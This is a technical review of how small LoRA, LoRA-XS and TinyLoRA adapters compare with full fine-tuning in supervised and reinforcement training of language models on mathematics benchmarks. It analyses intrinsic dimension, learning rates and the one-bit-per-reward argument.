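In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to measure intrinsic dimension. They kept the model fixed and varied how the training solutions were written, whereas earlier studies mostly compared models on a fixed task. They ran supervised fine-tuning of Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion weights, on each of 14 versions of the GSM8K training set. The versions included bare answers, short explanations, long explanations and programs.

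For each version they trained 30 adapters of increasing size. The smallest had rank 1 and covered only two matrices in each attention layer, and the largest had full rank in all layers. The intrinsic dimension is the parameter count of the smallest adapter that reached 63% training accuracy. This threshold is the same for every version and is 90% of the best accuracy that any version achieved after one pass through the data at full capacity. The table shows six of the versions. Test accuracy is an average over GSM8K and five variants with changed or harder problems.

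| Training solutions | Average length in tokens | Intrinsic dimension (millions) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 9 | 5,246 | 7.2 |
| Equations only | 43 | 533 | 22.1 |
| One or two sentences | 94 | 3.9 | 32.6 |
| One or two sentences plus eight unrelated steps | 879 | 1,969 | 11.7 |
| Free explanation by a larger model | 222 | 2.1 | 42.0 |
| Program that an interpreter runs | 189 | 1.5 | 46.2 |

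The first dimension exceeds the model's 4 billion weights because a full-rank adapter has two large matrices for each weight matrix.

Across all 14 versions, a lower dimension went with higher test accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. For solution length it was only 0.31. On the smaller Gemma-3 1B, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was 0.75. Other thresholds gave similar values for both models.

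The comparison between bare answers and free explanations also shows that more bits don't always require more directions. Measured by the base model's probabilities, an explanation contains about 3.6 times as much information as a bare answer, but an adapter needed about 2,500 times fewer parameters to reach the same accuracy with explanations. The intermediate steps break the problem into operations the model can already perform, while a bare answer requires it to do them all at once.

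By contrast, when half of the short explanations led to a wrong answer, the dimension rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion, and test accuracy fell from 32.6% to 20.6%. Contradictory examples share no rule that a small change to the model could capture.

Prasad and colleagues also conclude that larger models compress effective solutions better, but their measurements are mixed. With free explanations, the 4B model needed fewer parameters than the 1B model (2.1 million versus 7.3 million), but with short explanations it needed more (3.9 million versus 1.0 million). The models are also hard to compare because the accuracy threshold was 63% for the 4B model and 24.3% for the 1B model.

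### How far the number depends on the method

Intrinsic dimension depends on the whole training setup, and the choice of directions has a large effect. Adding a trainable scale for each layer reduced the dimension of BERT-Large on MRPC from 2,493 to 1,037. The LoRA measurements are in the millions partly because the smallest adapter that Prasad and colleagues tried already had hundreds of thousands of parameters. Their adapter sizes were also far apart, and five of the 14 versions of the 1B model have exactly the same dimension, 7.34 million, although their test accuracies range from 5.4% to 11.2%.

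The threshold matters as much. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that a ResNet, a more modern image network, needed 1,000 to 2,000 directions to reach the older convolutional network's target, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own higher accuracy. A 90% threshold can also be lenient. If full training reaches 85% on a balanced yes-or-no task, the target is 76.5%, while guessing gives 50%. A model can therefore pass with only about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing that full training achieves. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a 90% threshold would be a weak test of the claim that small adapters match full fine-tuning.

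The measured dimension also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Li and colleagues usually measured higher dimensions with Adam than with plain gradient descent, because Adam also raised the performance that the restricted network had to match. According to Cheng and colleagues, Gressmann and colleagues found that keeping the random directions fixed could impair training, and they drew new ones during the run.

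Araya and colleagues define intrinsic dimension without reference to an optimizer. They take the set of all weights that solve the task and find the smallest $d$ for which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets this set with probability one. On the problem of the ten sums, this gives 10. But if the set of solutions is bounded, a random plane with fewer dimensions than the full weight space has some chance of missing it, so the intrinsic dimension equals the total number of weights. Practical measurements avoid this by accepting approximate solutions, so they depend on a tolerance.

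Araya and colleagues tested whether training finds a solution when theory says one exists. They generated data with one small network and trained a wider one to imitate it. With 20 inputs, the theoretical range for the number of directions needed is 460 to 520, out of 2,200 weights, and gradient descent succeeded within that range. With 50 inputs, the range is 1,060 to 1,120, but gradient descent needed more directions than that, even though a random plane of the right size contained a solution. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of optimizing larger models.

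### What this means for the fourth premise

The one-bit bound implies that training on rewards provides little information to store. It applies to any model, however poor, and doesn't establish whether a small adapter can reach a better one. A low intrinsic dimension means that a small subspace contains a good solution. This depends on the model and the task, not on how many bits the training signal supplies.

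Low dimension therefore cannot follow from the one-bit bound. The MRPC and QQP labels are yes-or-no answers, so each example supplies at most one bit, just as a reward does. But the GSM8K experiments used complete written solutions as targets, which contain far more information, and an adapter with about 2 million parameters still reached the threshold. The shuffled-digit results also show that the number of bits doesn't determine the dimension, since tasks with equal limits on bits had very different dimensions.

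The fourth premise works only if the adapter's directions also lead to a good model and training can find that model. Measurements on language models make the first condition plausible, but they come from supervised training and mostly use a lenient threshold. The second condition depends on optimization, so counting directions cannot establish it either.

The work of Prasad and colleagues points to a reason, unrelated to the size of the reward, why small adapters may suit reinforcement fine-tuning. Besides dimension, the best predictor of test accuracy was how predictable the training solutions were to the base model, token by token (correlation 0.82). They suggest that text that is already likely under the model takes fewer parameters to learn. In reinforcement fine-tuning the model writes all its own training text, so this text is always fairly likely under the current weights. This explanation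 would also fit the small weight changes in on-policy distillation. Prasad and colleagues trained only on solutions written by other models, so their experiments do not test it.

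## Reinforcement fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters

The fourth premise is that an adapter with enough storage can learn the task. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training small adapters and whole models on the same mathematics problems, and rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Rank 1 came close to full fine-tuning in some independent comparisons but learned nothing measurable in another. Differences in the learning rate may explain part of the disagreement.

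### The runs on GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath

For its runs on GSM8K and MATH, Thinking Machines Lab chose Llama-3.1-8B to avoid the mathematics in Qwen's pretraining data. It used a plain policy gradient with the group's mean reward as the baseline. For each answer, training raises

$$\sum_t \frac{p_{\text{learner}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{sampler}}(y_t)}\,\text{Adv}.$$

The fraction compares the probability that the model in training gives to token $y_t$ with the probability that the copy that wrote the answer gave it. It corrects for small differences between the two copies.

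The best learning rate differs between adapters and full fine-tuning, so a comparison at a single rate could favor either one. The lab therefore trained each configuration at a range of learning rates and compared the best results. On both datasets, adapters of every rank, including rank 1, reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning. Adapters also came close to their best accuracy over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

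That wider range is useful in practice, but it slightly complicates the comparison. Each method's peak is the best of several noisy runs, so a method with more runs near the top is more likely to get a high peak by chance. The effect is probably small, but it could hide a small deficit in the adapters.

The lab then trained Qwen3-8B-base on DeepMath, a dataset of about 103,000 problems that are generally harder than those in MATH. It limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which left room for backtracking but kept scores below what longer reasoning would allow. With the best learning rate for each configuration, the adapters and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves, both on DeepMath and on held-out problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This run is larger than the Llama runs but harder to interpret, because it used a Qwen model.

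### The contrast with supervised training

In its supervised runs, the lab trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 for one pass over Tulu3, a dataset of instructions and responses, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. Under full fine-tuning and at high ranks, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The lower an adapter's rank, the earlier it departed from this trend and began to improve more slowly.

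This contrast is the best experimental support for the one-bit argument. Small adapters fell behind when every token was a target, but not when each answer had only a score. However, the supervised runs measured log loss, which averages over every token of the test text and can reveal very small gaps. The reinforcement runs measured accuracy, which is much noisier and might not show gaps as small as some of those in the supervised runs. The training text also came from a different source, since in reinforcement learning the model writes its own.

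In supervised training, adapters can perform much worse than full fine-tuning when the task is new to the model. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on conversations that follow multi-step procedures. On 2,700 insurance conversations, a judge model scored task success at 4.47 for full fine-tuning and 2.10 for a rank-128 adapter. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 reduced the average gap across all criteria only from 2.17 to 1.93, so the adapter's limited storage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

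### Learning rate and placement

Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for adapters is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Supervised sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8, and the reinforcement runs showed the same pattern. The lab has no adequate explanation for this ratio. Treating full fine-tuning as LoRA at full rank suggests a ratio of the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which for Llama-3.1-8B is $4096 / 64 = 64$.

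The best ratio also depends on run length. Since $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and the adapter becomes more responsive as $B$ grows. Preliminary evidence suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs of fewer than roughly 100 steps.

The adapters also have to cover the MLP layers, which contain most of the parameters. In the lab's supervised runs, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers (0.24 billion parameters) did better than a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers (0.25 billion). Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH. This may be because the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how a training step for one token changes the model's predictions for others, so an adapter that leaves them out cannot imitate the early steps of full fine-tuning.

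A rank-$r$ LoRA adapter is a sum of $r$ rank-1 terms, and each term receives the same expected update at the first step. LoRA multiplies the sum by $1/r$, so the expected change to the weights is the same at every rank. The early learning curves were so similar across ranks that the lab suspected a bug had made the program ignore the rank setting. Equal results at rank 1 and rank 256 in a short run are therefore partly due to this scaling, whether or not rewards carry few bits.

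### Independent runs

Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 comparison with its TRL library. It trained SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, for 500 steps on a set of mathematics problems, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for the adapter and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The two average reward curves matched. They measure reward on the training problems, so the models may not have done equally well on new ones.

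Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, but *RL Learning with LoRA*, by the pseudonymous developer kalomaze, tests other kinds of task using prime-rl, an open training library. In the simplest task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct sorts names alphabetically over several turns of a conversation, adding new names as they arrive. Full fine-tuning stayed only slightly ahead of rank 1.

In a harder task, the same model had to put shuffled sentences back in order and earned a reward only if the order was perfect. Over 100 steps, ranks 1 and 4 clearly trailed ranks 16 and 64, though their rewards were still rising at the end. The gaps between ranks were wider on long mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Neither experiment included full fine-tuning, so they don't measure how far rank 1 falls short of training all the weights.

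Higher ranks may have learned faster partly because they took larger steps. kalomaze multiplied $BA$ by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead of $\alpha/r$, after finding that higher ranks started more slowly with $\alpha/r$. The Adam optimizer moves each parameter by about the learning rate regardless of the size of its gradient, so with this scaling the first change to the weights is about eight times as large at rank 64 as at rank 1. A learning-rate sweep for each rank, as in Thinking Machines Lab's runs, would separate the effect of rank from that of step size.

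### Tina

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026), in *Tina*, trained rank-32 adapters on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already been taught to reason using DeepSeek-R1's answers. They reused the datasets and reward designs of five models that other teams had trained from the same base model by updating all its weights. The table gives the average score in percent on six mathematics and science benchmarks, where the base model scored 41.2.

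| Training recipe | Tina adapter, best checkpoint | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 48.2 | 44.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 48.4 | 48.7 |
| Open-RS1 | 48.6 | 44.5 |
| Open-RS2 | 50.6 | 41.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 49.5 | 46.1 |

The adapters appear to beat the fully trained models in four of the five comparisons, but the method favors the adapters. Wang and colleagues saved many checkpoints of each adapter, tested them all on the six benchmarks, and reported the best, while each fully trained model had only one score. For Open-RS2, the 17 adapter checkpoints average 46.0. The best scored 50.6 at step 450, and the checkpoint 50 steps later scored 43.1.

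For DeepScaleR, Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by repeating the tests on three small competition benchmarks ten times and adding a seventh benchmark. The adapter scored 48.27, the fully trained model 48.36, and the base model 45.77. The adapter and full fine-tuning were practically equal, but both improved on the base model by only about 2.5 points, so there was little room for them to differ.

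The adapters were also much cheaper. The best one cost about 9 dollars to train and test, counting only the work up to the winning checkpoint. Training it for a full pass through the data and testing every checkpoint cost about 31 dollars.

Rank had little effect. On a set of 1,390 problems, the best checkpoints at ranks 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 scored 47.7, 47.9, 48.9, 48.5 and 47.0. These scores varied less than those of successive checkpoints in a single run. Wang and colleagues did not test rank 1.

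Longer training made some adapters worse. The DeepScaleR adapter peaked at step 1,000, fell to 34.5 by step 2,500, well below the base model, and recovered only to 44.2 by step 5,000. Without a fully trained run under the same settings, we can't tell whether the low rank caused the decline.

### A comparison in which rank 1 learned nothing

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared more than 12 adapter designs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues used. They trained on about 17,400 mathematics problems for 1,024 steps, with right-or-wrong rewards and eight answers per problem, and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. One design, DoRA, is a variant of LoRA that trains the length and direction of each column of the weight matrix separately.

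The published averages are not plain means of the six benchmark scores, so the table gives both.

| What was trained | Published average (%) | Plain mean of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 44.9 | 38.8 |

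Rank 1 did not improve on the base model by either measure. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters and advise against using standard LoRA by default.

Their learning rate is a likely alternative explanation. They used 0.00001 for every method, including full fine-tuning, and in their additional LoRA runs they tried only lower rates. If adapters need a rate ten times as high, a shared rate cannot be best for both, and the adapters may have learned too slowly. A shortage of storage is unlikely. If the batch size of 128 counts answers, the run supplied at most about 131,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter covering all layers of this model would have roughly 700,000 parameters. (The paper gives the rank-1 adapter's share of the weights as 0.0015%, but a thirty-second of the 1.55% it gives for rank 32 would be 0.048%.)

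The differences between methods are also small compared with the noise. Rank 16 scored 1.4 points higher than rank 32, although more capacity should not lower the score, and that gap is more than half of the gap between rank 32 and full fine-tuning. On the larger 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the published averages for LoRA and DoRA were 54.8 and 55.0.

Other results are too extreme to be noise. PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest directions of the frozen weight matrix instead of from zero, scored 0.2. Thinking Machines Lab had listed PiSSA's performance under the lab's method as an open question. PiSSA has as many trainable parameters as LoRA of the same rank, so its low score must come from the training process, not a lack of capacity.

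### Shortfalls reported in 2026

*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) uses nearly the same setup as Thinking Machines Lab's largest run but gets a different result. The study trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath, with eight answers per problem, the same $\alpha$ of 32, and one training protocol for all ranks.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
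| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Rank 1 tied for the best result, which agrees with the one-bit argument, and the largest adapters collapsed. Larger batches did not prevent the collapse, although in a single pass through the data they also mean fewer training steps. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to the combined effect of batch size, number of steps, learning-rate schedule and other settings. In their setup, a constant learning rate, which Thinking Machines Lab had used, made every method collapse at the standard batch size of 64.

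The QuanTA adapter outperformed low-rank LoRA, reaching 84.0%, almost 5 points more than rank 1. It builds its weight change from a chain of small tensors, so it can change a matrix in many directions at once. Its two versions have 7.7 million and 35.3 million parameters, compared with 2.7 million for rank 1. Kazakov and Javat report that QuanTA and DoRA are competitive with full fine-tuning.

On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus learned almost nothing, with their best adapters scoring between 2.3% and 3.9%. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the amount of pretraining matters, since both models were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. A simpler possibility is that the problems were too hard for these models to earn rewards. At a pass rate of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer and do not change the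 weights. Thinking Machines Lab's Llama runs used easier problems.

Zhang, Zhu and Lee (2026), in *Hybrid-LoRA*, report that adapters persistently trail full fine-tuning on mathematics, science and coding. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, with rank-16 adapters and a learning rate 25 times as high for adapters as for fully trained weights. Hybrid-LoRA uses a short adapter run to find the weight matrices that adapters affect least, trains those matrices in full, up to 10% of the weights, and puts adapters on the rest. This hybrid closely matched full fine-tuning and beat the best of four pure adapter methods by an average of 4.36%, so the pure adapters probably trailed full fine-tuning by a similar margin. An unsuitable learning rate is a less obvious explanation for the gap here than in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, but each method used one fixed rate, which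 may not have been the best for it.

The gap between an adapter and full fine-tuning can be small even when feedback is denser. *SRPO* (2026) describes training for long reasoning tasks in which the model reflects on its attempts and receives feedback at every token. A rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem.

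### What a match shows

The one-bit argument predicts that rank 1 will match the accuracy of full fine-tuning, but this would also happen if the task required little of the base model. Gernitis's project, where rank 1 also matched full fine-tuning, shows how this can happen. Before training, a single sampled answer was correct on 30% of a set of MATH problems, and at least one of four sampled answers was correct on 54%. After training on right-or-wrong rewards, the model's most likely answer was correct on about 52% of a smaller test set. The two tests differ in several settings, but the figures suggest that training mostly taught the model to choose answers it could already find. Almost any adapter that can adjust the model's preferences might be enough for that.

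One of the Tina runs provides similar evidence. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter only on rewards for format, such as layout, length and avoiding repetition. Its best checkpoint scored 50.6, compared with 49.5 for the same recipe with rewards that included correctness. Picking the best checkpoint inflates both scores, but the result makes it hard to attribute the gains to information about which answers are right. Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA quickly learns the form of a reasoned answer and leaves the model's knowledge intact.

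The two methods can also match in accuracy but produce different models. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke down the weight matrices from both methods into directions ranked by strength and found very different structures. Models that solve the same share of test problems can still differ on other tasks.

A stricter test would use enough episodes to fill a small adapter. If the argument is right, low ranks should then fall behind in reinforcement learning as they do in supervised training, at a point that depends on rank. Testing Schulman's prediction that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero would come closer to this than the experiments described here, because the R1-Zero run had about 17 times as many episodes as the MATH run.

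It would also test a different kind of network, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts. Thinking Machines Lab used supervised training in its experiment with adapters on such a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and put a separate adapter on each expert. The lab lists the best way to adapt these layers as an open question.

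## Reinforcement fine-tuning with fewer than a thousand parameters

A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million trainable parameters, which can easily store the bits in a typical run of rewards. Other adapters are thousands of times smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters. Those parameters hold far fewer bits than the rewards could have supplied, so ample storage cannot explain why the training worked.

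### From LoRA to a single parameter

LoRA's minimum size depends on the model's width, because even at rank 1 it needs $2d$ trainable parameters to adapt a $d \times d$ matrix.

Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, removed this dependence on width. They freeze both thin matrices and train a small square matrix between them. The frozen matrices come from the singular value decomposition of $W$, which splits a matrix into parts that each have an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Keeping only the $r$ strongest parts gives the approximation $W \approx U \Sigma V^\top$, in which $V$ holds the input directions, $U$ the output directions and $\Sigma$ the strengths. The adapted model uses

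$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^\top,$$

and training adjusts only $R$, which has $r$ rows and $r$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how much of the input along direction $j$ the layer sends out along direction $i$. At rank 1, $R$ is a single number that makes the strongest part of the matrix stronger or weaker.

Bałazy and colleagues chose singular directions on the heuristic that fine-tuning gradients should resemble the pretraining gradients that produced $W$. The benefit was modest in rank-4 tests with RoBERTa-Large, where singular directions beat random ones by 1.6 to 2.1 points on three language tasks and tied on a fourth.

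Their experiments used supervised training, and accuracy fell as the adapter shrank. Mistral-7B reached 68.0% on GSM8K with 920,000 trainable parameters, 63.2% with 230,000 and 57.9% with 57,000, compared with 67.0% for full fine-tuning.

TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, changes the weights in the same way but does not train $R$ directly. It builds $R$ as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

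$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

Each $P_i$ is an $r \times r$ matrix of random numbers that never changes, and training adjusts only the $u$ coefficients $v_i$. Suppose that $r = 2$ and $u = 1$, and that the random matrix for one layer is

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If training sets $v_1$ to 0.05, $R$ is this matrix multiplied by 0.05. Changing $v_1$ changes all four entries in proportion.

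Many matrices in the network can also share the same coefficients. If all of them do and $u = 1$, a single number controls the whole adapter, although each matrix still changes differently because it has its own $P_1$. Li and colleagues used a similar method to measure intrinsic dimension, except that here the random directions stay within the strongest directions of each weight matrix.

The next table gives the smallest possible adapter of each kind for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with seven adapted matrices in each.

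| Adapter | Trainable part | Smallest size |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Two thin matrices per weight matrix | about 3 million |
| LoRA-XS | One $r \times r$ matrix per weight matrix | 224 |
| TinyLoRA | $u$ coefficients, shared across weight matrices | 1 |

The number 13 probably comes from this sharing. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 adapted matrices across its 28 layers, and if every 16 matrices share one coefficient, the model needs 13 coefficients.

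Morris and colleagues tuned the design on models with 3 billion parameters. Raising the frozen rank $r$ from 1 to 2 helped a little and higher values hurt, so they used 2. For a fixed number of parameters, giving each matrix its own few coefficients worked better than sharing a longer list among matrices. Storing the coefficients with 32 bits instead of 16 gave better accuracy for the same number of bytes.

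### Results on GSM8K

In the main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward. The model wrote four answers per problem in each of three passes. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaged over three random seeds. This avoids the shared learning rate that weakened the comparison by Yin and colleagues. Morris and colleagues also trained the same adapters with SFT.

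| Trainable parameters | Accuracy after GRPO (%) | Accuracy after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

A single trained parameter raised accuracy by about 4 points under GRPO. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters.

It is not entirely certain which model produced these figures. Morris and colleagues also report 94.7% with 13 parameters and about 82% with one for Qwen3-8B, but they cite the same graph, which they label Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

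### Counting the bits

We can check the storage argument directly with this run. The model made three passes over 7,500 problems and gave four answers per problem in each pass. That produced 90,000 episodes, so the rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, less than a four-hundredth of that amount.

By a stricter count, the 12 rewards for each problem carry at most about 3.7 bits, since each problem has one correct answer. The whole dataset then supplies at most about 28,000 bits, still more than 130 times what the adapter can hold.

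The third premise of the one-bit argument, that the adapter can store more bits than the rewards supply, is therefore false for this run. Yet the adapter came within 5 points of full fine-tuning. The bound of one bit per episode is far too loose to explain this result. If it were the reason small adapters work, this one should have been too small.

The adapter's size gives a much tighter limit on what it learned. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have $2^{208}$ possible settings, so the trained adapter contains at most 208 bits about the reward function, even if the rewards provided more. That is less than 0.03 bits per training problem, far too little to store the answers. The gain must come from a change that helps with many problems at once, and that change must be reachable by combining 13 fixed random directions. Whether such a change is reachable depends on the pretrained model and the task,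 as intrinsic dimension does, and not on the reward.

A small description also limits how far accuracy can drop on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved such a bound for models that sample their answers. Let $m$ be the number of training problems, $n$ the number of answers sampled for each, and $C$ the size of the compressed adapter in bits. For a right-or-wrong reward, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

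$$\text{new accuracy} \ge \text{training accuracy} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $C = 208$, $m = 7{,}500$, $\delta = 0.05$ and many sampled answers, the subtracted term is about 0.10, so accuracy on new problems is at most about 10 points below training accuracy. For an uncompressed rank-1 adapter of 48 million bits, the term exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound concerns generalization and does not imply that a small adapter will reach high training accuracy.

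### Training on harder problems

Morris and colleagues also trained on 8,523 harder mathematics problems, using the settings from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning on ten open models. The model wrote eight answers per problem in each of three passes, or about 205,000 episodes in total. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks, and the last column gives the gain in that average as a share of the gain from full fine-tuning.

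| Trainable parameters | Storage at 16 bits each | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Average (%) | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million bits | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |

An adapter with 6,272 parameters, which holds about 100,000 bits, averaged 53.8%, and the one with 16 times as many parameters averaged only 0.8 points more. Performance therefore did not improve sharply once storage passed about 205,000 bits, as it should have if it depended on having enough storage for the rewards.

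The average weights AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40, as heavily as the much larger GSM8K. Those two small tests account for about 6 of the 10 points gained by training 13 parameters.

The starting accuracy is a more serious problem. Morris and colleagues took the rows for the untrained model and for full fine-tuning from Zeng and colleagues and labelled them Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the original table, those numbers are for Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Zeng and colleagues also tested the untrained model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, but sampled randomly from the trained one. If the adapters started from the instruction-tuned model, the table omits their true starting accuracy, and the shares in the last column are only approximate.

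On GSM8K, training 13 parameters raises accuracy by 15 points when the untrained model starts at 76%, but by less than 4 when it starts at 88.2%, although the final accuracy is nearly the same (91% and 91.8%). The two baselines come from different model versions and probably also from different prompts and decoding settings, so we cannot attribute the gap between them to one cause. But part of the 15-point gain may come from presenting answers in the form the checker accepts, or from sampling less erratically, rather than from better arithmetic.

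### Model size and model family

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute numbers, to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned performance. In the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, training 16 parameters gave the 3-billion-parameter model about 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 13 gave the 7-billion-parameter model 66%. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend in supervised training. Morris and colleagues infer that a handful of parameters might be enough to train models with a trillion weights for many tasks, but the models compared were all far smaller.

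Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters but reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-weight Llama model averaged 60% and the Qwen model of that size averaged 74%. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Evidence that Qwen2.5 can complete test problems from memory makes this plausible, but differences in architecture could also contribute.

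Small adapters worked less well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. Full fine-tuning raised its average from 37.2% to 59.5%. An adapter with 196 parameters achieved 29% of that gain, reaching 43.7%, and one with 100,352 parameters achieved 80%, reaching 55.0%. The claim that TinyLoRA recovers 90% of the improvement with a thousandth of the parameters therefore does not hold for every model.

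Answer length is one possible reason. Morris and colleagues suggest that learning to write longer answers takes few parameters and explains much of the gain. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, reinforcement learning lengthened the answers of nine out of ten models, all except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If small adapters mainly lengthen answers, this model had less to gain from them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

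### Supervised training, distillation and other tasks

The gap between GRPO and SFT at 13 parameters is the main evidence that reinforcement learning needs less capacity, but only GRPO trained on the model's own answers. Running SFT on correct answers sampled from the model would show whether SFT's low score comes from the lack of rewards or from the unfamiliar text.

Distillation partly answers this, because it trains on the model's own answers but supplies a target at every token. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA adapter, then distilled it into a student with a TinyLoRA adapter. On mathematics, the student earned rewards about 10% higher than a TinyLoRA adapter trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. If a signal with more bits required a larger adapter, these per-token targets should have been harder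 to fit. The result suggests that the source of the text matters more than the number of bits in the signal. However, the teacher had already found the solution, so the student's task was easier than learning from rewards alone.

Zhu and colleagues also extended TinyLoRA beyond mathematics, the only subject that Morris and colleagues tested, to programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. Across the four areas, the compressed students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their adapters compressed to about a fifteen-thousandth of the teachers' size on average. The students' guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11% below their measured accuracy. These results show that a very small adapter can represent what reinforcement learning taught in these areas, but not that training such an adapter on right-or-wrong rewards would find the same solution.

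*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA adapters with between a handful and a few hundred parameters to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it. The 7-billion-parameter model that controls the robot had already learned to perform the tasks, so the adapter only has to change how the robot moves.

### Search without gradients

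An adapter with only a few parameters can be trained without gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, used Bayesian optimization, a standard way to tune a few settings when each test takes a lot of time or computing. Their program picks values for the adapter's parameters, tests the adapted model on a batch of training problems and counts the correct answers. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the pass rate for untried values, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and uses it to choose the next values to test.

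For a fair comparison with GRPO, they limited the search to the range GRPO could have reached with the Adam optimizer, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. They gave both methods the same adapters, training data and number of generated answers. The study covers 2,098 training runs on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

With four parameters or fewer, the search matched or exceeded GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B with two parameters, it beat GRPO by 4.9 points on GSM8K with random sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.0. Since Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely responds to so few parameters, the tie may mean that neither method improved the model much.

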